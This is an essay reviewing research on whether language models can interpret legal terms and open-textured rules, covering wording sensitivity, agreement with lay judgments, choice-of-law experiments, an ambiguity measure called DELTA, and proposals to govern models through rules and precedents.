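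Matching a case to a term draws on familiarity with the term and observation of the facts. A model gets the facts from somebody's description, and whoever writes that the teacher "humiliated" the pupil has already done some of the matching. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, suspect that a model asked about meaning draws mainly on what people say about words, in dictionaries and online forums, and less on how people use them. If so, the model may share the faults of dictionaries, which led Tobia's participants to count baby carriers as vehicles.

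A model can agree with people, be consistent, or be right, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, a model that answers "yes" to every question is perfectly consistent, but that doesn't make its answers right. A model that repeats a profession's mistaken view of fair pay is wrong even though it agrees with people.

### The same question in nine wordings

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. He later asked about "physically restrained" in a case about threatening someone with a gun. He argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they are trained on text ranging from dissertations to gossip magazines.

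Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reply in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that judges should not put such questions to chatbots, because very slight changes in wording can reverse the answer. They deliberately searched for such changes, so their result shows that a lawyer could manipulate a chatbot, but not how often innocent rewording changes the answer.

Purushothama and colleagues tested this more systematically. They gave 15 models, nearly all released in 2023 or 2024, 138 short stories about insurance claims and asked whether the policy covered the loss. They worded each question in nine ways, for example by offering "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a story produced the same verdict in all nine wordings. Even in the plainest wording, three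 models each gave the same answer to all 138 stories.

These figures make models look worse than they now are. Some of the wordings contained double negatives that would confuse people too. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them partly for that reason, because Newsom's argument relies on the quantity of text. GPT-4, the most heavily developed of the 15, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 stories.

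Later models are less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found GPT-5, released in 2025, fairly consistent under rewording when it reasoned before answering. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models and also found them much less sensitive to paraphrase than work on earlier models would have suggested. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a weak objection to the newest models, though it remains a concern for a judge who uses an old or small one.

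### Agreement with people

Language models' consistency has improved faster than their agreement with people. About thirty people had judged each of the insurance stories. With the best wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the policy covered the loss. With a cut-off chosen in hindsight, they predicted the majority's verdict in 83 per cent of the stories, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen's team found even GPT-5's agreement with people lacking.

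In one case that GPT-4 got wrong, Belinda has insurance for "escape of water" from an internal source. She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that she was covered, but only 17 per cent of people agreed. The researchers had asked it to consider how ordinary speakers understand "internal source", and a bathtub plainly is one. Most people presumably noticed that paint is not water. If so, GPT-4 applied "internal source" correctly but did not account for "water", and a judge who asks a model only about the disputed term could cause the same mistake.

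Scholars disagree about how good 83 per cent is. Martínez, whose work Purushothama and colleagues discuss, used real American cases and found that GPT-4's answers matched the majority lay view 78 per cent of the time, and he concluded that models can track ordinary opinion at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues answer that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time with no reliable sign of when. They can both be right, because a model that is no worse than a judge at guessing what the public thinks may be worth consulting, even though its answer is a poor reason for the judge to abandon a well-supported view. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein go further and conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

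The most favourable result comes from Kruse (2026), who had GPT-4o answer Tobia's survey in the roles of 2,835 imaginary people with realistic backgrounds. The model's answers did not differ significantly from those of the real participants (p = 0.915), but a high p-value does not show that there was no difference. Two sets of answers can also have the same overall spread and still differ about particular objects. Tobia published his results in 2020, so GPT-4o's training data may have included them, a concern that Kruse addresses.

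When people are evenly divided, as they were about canoes, no yes-or-no answer can match their judgment, and a model could only report the division. Asking several models won't necessarily reveal that division, and may reveal a different one among the models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, the five models agreed with one another on hard cases at a rate close to chance when they answered immediately. They agreed more when they reasoned first, but some disagreement remained. Two people who consult different models may therefore get opposite answers, even if each model answers consistently.

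### A perfect score under an open standard

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave language models a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 American federal judges. In the case, a man has badly injured his passenger in a car accident, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000, and Nebraska law has no limit. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

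In half the versions, the case is in Wyoming, which has a simple rule that courts use the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it is in South Dakota, where courts use the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. They also varied which of the two people seemed more sympathetic.

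GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs and Gemini 3 Pro also gave it every time, while the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. In the Wyoming cases this is a success, because nobody doubts where the car crashed. Posner and Saran are less sure about South Dakota. The place of injury is one factor its courts must consider, and the sources in the file allow them to depart from the law of the shared home for several reasons. One judge chose Kansas because the accident happened there, the car was rented there and the passenger went to hospital there. That is a defensible reading of "most significant relationship". GPT-5 reliably adopted the leading interpretation in its hundred South Dakota runs, but that doesn't show that this judge made a mistake.

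The judges may also have thought it unjust to leave the passenger with a third of what she was owed, a consideration the test did not count. Only 31 per cent applied the limit on damages, although it was the expected answer in 46 per cent of their cases. They avoided it more often under the South Dakota standard, perhaps because that looser standard gave them more room to act on their sense of injustice.

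GPT-4.1, an older model, was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, apparently because it favoured the law of the shared home whatever each state's courts required. Testing it only on South Dakota's standard, the harder of the two, would have produced a misleading perfect score.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 exam answers. They agreed well where the regulations prescribed how to mark. Where the regulations gave no instruction, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models gave marks at or near the majority's reading. Someone who saw only the models' marks would have guessed that the regulations settled the matter. Agreement among models is weaker evidence that a case has an answer than agreement among trained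 people, because developers train the models on overlapping text, so their judgments are not independent.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind Newsom's question about "landscaping": that it has one correct answer, and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics have attacked the second assumption. Better models weaken that criticism, but they don't support the first assumption. The danger of relying on a model also depends on the question. Another judge, Joshua Deahl, asked a chatbot whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour when it is 98°F outside. A model trained on a lot of veterinary writing can help with that question because the effects of heat on dogs are a matter of fact, but no comparable body of knowledge settles whether a trampoline is landscaping.

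### Measuring how far a rule leaves people divided

Companies also write principles for models themselves to follow, and these contain words like "helpful" and "harmful" that different interpreters apply differently. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Clifford and colleagues in which different systems applied the same written "constitution" and agreed only 73 per cent of the time. Clifford and colleagues concluded that one can't evaluate such principles separately from whoever interprets them.

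Dong and colleagues also summarise *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He and colleagues, 2025), which used a panel of models to judge whether conduct complied with a rule. The paper treated the rule as more ambiguous the more evenly the verdicts divided. It borrowed two remedies from law. One is to revise the rule repeatedly, as a government agency does. The other is to tell the interpreter how to read it, as canons of interpretation do. Hart's point about canons applies here too, since instructions for reading a rule also contain general words.

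In October 2026 Dong and colleagues proposed a more general measure, called DELTA. Each person, or rater, considers a rule and a case and answers two questions: does the rule permit this, and does it prohibit this? A rater's score x is 1 if she thinks the rule permits the case, 0 if she thinks it prohibits it, and 0.5 if her answers point neither way. For example, a rule against using AI for homework does not obviously permit or prohibit a student's using it to quiz herself. If x̄ is the average of the raters' scores, the disagreement about the case is

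d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The value of d is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when the answers balance exactly. If 24 of 30 people think a park rule permits canoes and 6 think it prohibits them, x̄ is 0.8 and d is 0.64. A rule's DELTA score is the average d over all the cases considered.

A case can get the maximum score because people disagree or because each of them is undecided, two possibilities that Tobia's yes-or-no questions about canoes could not tell apart. The formula separates them, because for ℓ raters

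d = (4/ℓ) Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²

where xₖ is the score of rater k and s² is the variance of the scores. The first part measures indecision within each person, and the second measures disagreement between people.

To test the measure, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a close copy of the legal test for incitement. They drew 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, divided equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The researchers also calculated scores from the answers of a language model playing various imaginary people. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean they put the policies in the same order. This correlation is moderate, and the test covered only one topic and 20 policies. The method still matched the human judgments much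 better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was, which probably gives better scores to policies that sound decisive.

The measure shows drafters which clauses divide people, so they can rewrite them. It may also discourage drafters from leaving a rule vague to win support. In public consultations that Dong and colleagues analysed, more ambiguous proposals did not attract broader support from opposing groups. But the measure depends on the cases people think to include, and Dong and colleagues admit that it may miss cases no author would have anticipated. For example, "dead" would probably have scored close to zero in 1930.

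### Governing models by rules and precedents

If new principles always need interpreting, developers could supply decided cases along with them. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, proposed this after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had consulted members of the public about principles for a model. He feared that people in such exercises agree on attractive words but not on what they mean. Under his proposal, when someone supports a principle such as fairness, a model generates examples of how it might apply, and that person marks the ones that fit what they meant. Researchers then look for cases that people decide in the same way even though they favour different principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements". The commissioners who agreed about experiments but not about why reached agreements of this kind.

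*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges. A judge extends the pattern of past decisions to a new case, and a model extends the patterns in its training data to a new request. When several answers fit the pattern equally well, the judge and the model both need values to choose one.

The comparison is weakest where it treats training data as precedent. A court that sets a precedent has considered a dispute, has authority to settle it and usually gives reasons. Training data include jokes, insults and advertisements, and nobody decided that a model should be bound by them. Caputo's 2024 proposal avoids this problem because people would decide the generated cases. But he warns that models tend to produce likely text, so their examples may cluster around the core of a word's meaning, whereas the most useful precedents come from the penumbra.

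A finite set of verdicts fits a great many rules, and the best way to address this problem is to record the reasons for the verdicts as well. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes a theory by the philosopher John Horty that shows how this helps. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle under the park rule because its dangerous speed matters more than its recreational use. Later courts must then exclude a motorised scooter that is just as fast, even if people ride it for fun. They must admit a child's tricycle, since there is no reason to exclude it. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court is free to decide either way. Each such decision binds later courts and leaves fewer questions open.

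This improves on a bare list of outcomes, although someone still has to judge whether a slower scooter is dangerous in the relevant way. Heydari and Leowald's own design has a similar limit. They want a language model to translate laws and arguments into a formal language so that a separate program can check every inference. That program could not check a premise such as the claim that the teacher injured the pupil, and they accept that people may still dispute such premises.

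### Whether open norms need a continuing practice

In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) argues that no amount of training will close this gap. "Metis" is a Greek word for practical knowledge gained through experience, and Li thinks some computer tasks require practical knowledge that people destroy when they try to formalise it. Applying open-textured norms is one of his examples. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that a community's continuing practice, not the rule's text, fixes what a rule means in a new case.

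Li borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, in which people lack information, and equivocality, in which they interpret the same information in conflicting ways. Suppose that during a disputed election a post full of ambiguous metaphors spreads to two million people, and a program rates it 73 per cent likely to be incitement. More data could show how closely the post resembles ones that moderators removed before, but not whether people ought to count it as incitement or as protest. Li concludes that only people negotiating with one another can settle that question.

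Li's argument supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. A community's writing contains much of what it has settled, which is why models handle the cases of buses and broken arms without trouble. When people disagree about what a norm means, neither a model nor an individual human expert can settle the question by examining it more closely. A model could still help people negotiate by pointing out readings they have overlooked, much as Waldon and colleagues recommend that judges use chatbots to find neglected arguments. One of Li's own examples also fits his conclusion badly. In it, a person decides alone whether her project has made "reasonable progress" under the vague terms of a grant. If she can do this, applying an open norm does not always require negotiation.

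Li's best reply is that she has learned the practice and remains answerable to others who share it, whereas a model has only a record of what they did. In 1960, a model could not have determined from existing writing whether a patient with a destroyed brain and a beating heart was dead. It might have correctly predicted what doctors and legislators would decide, but only their decision would have settled the matter. Retraining the model afterwards would update it without giving it any part in the decision.

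This reply works as long as people make up their own minds. But if enough people ask a model whether wiping a man's phone injures him, and start to use "injure" as it does, its answer becomes part of the practice. In a later survey, nearly everyone would agree with the model, but that would not be evidence that its first answer was right.
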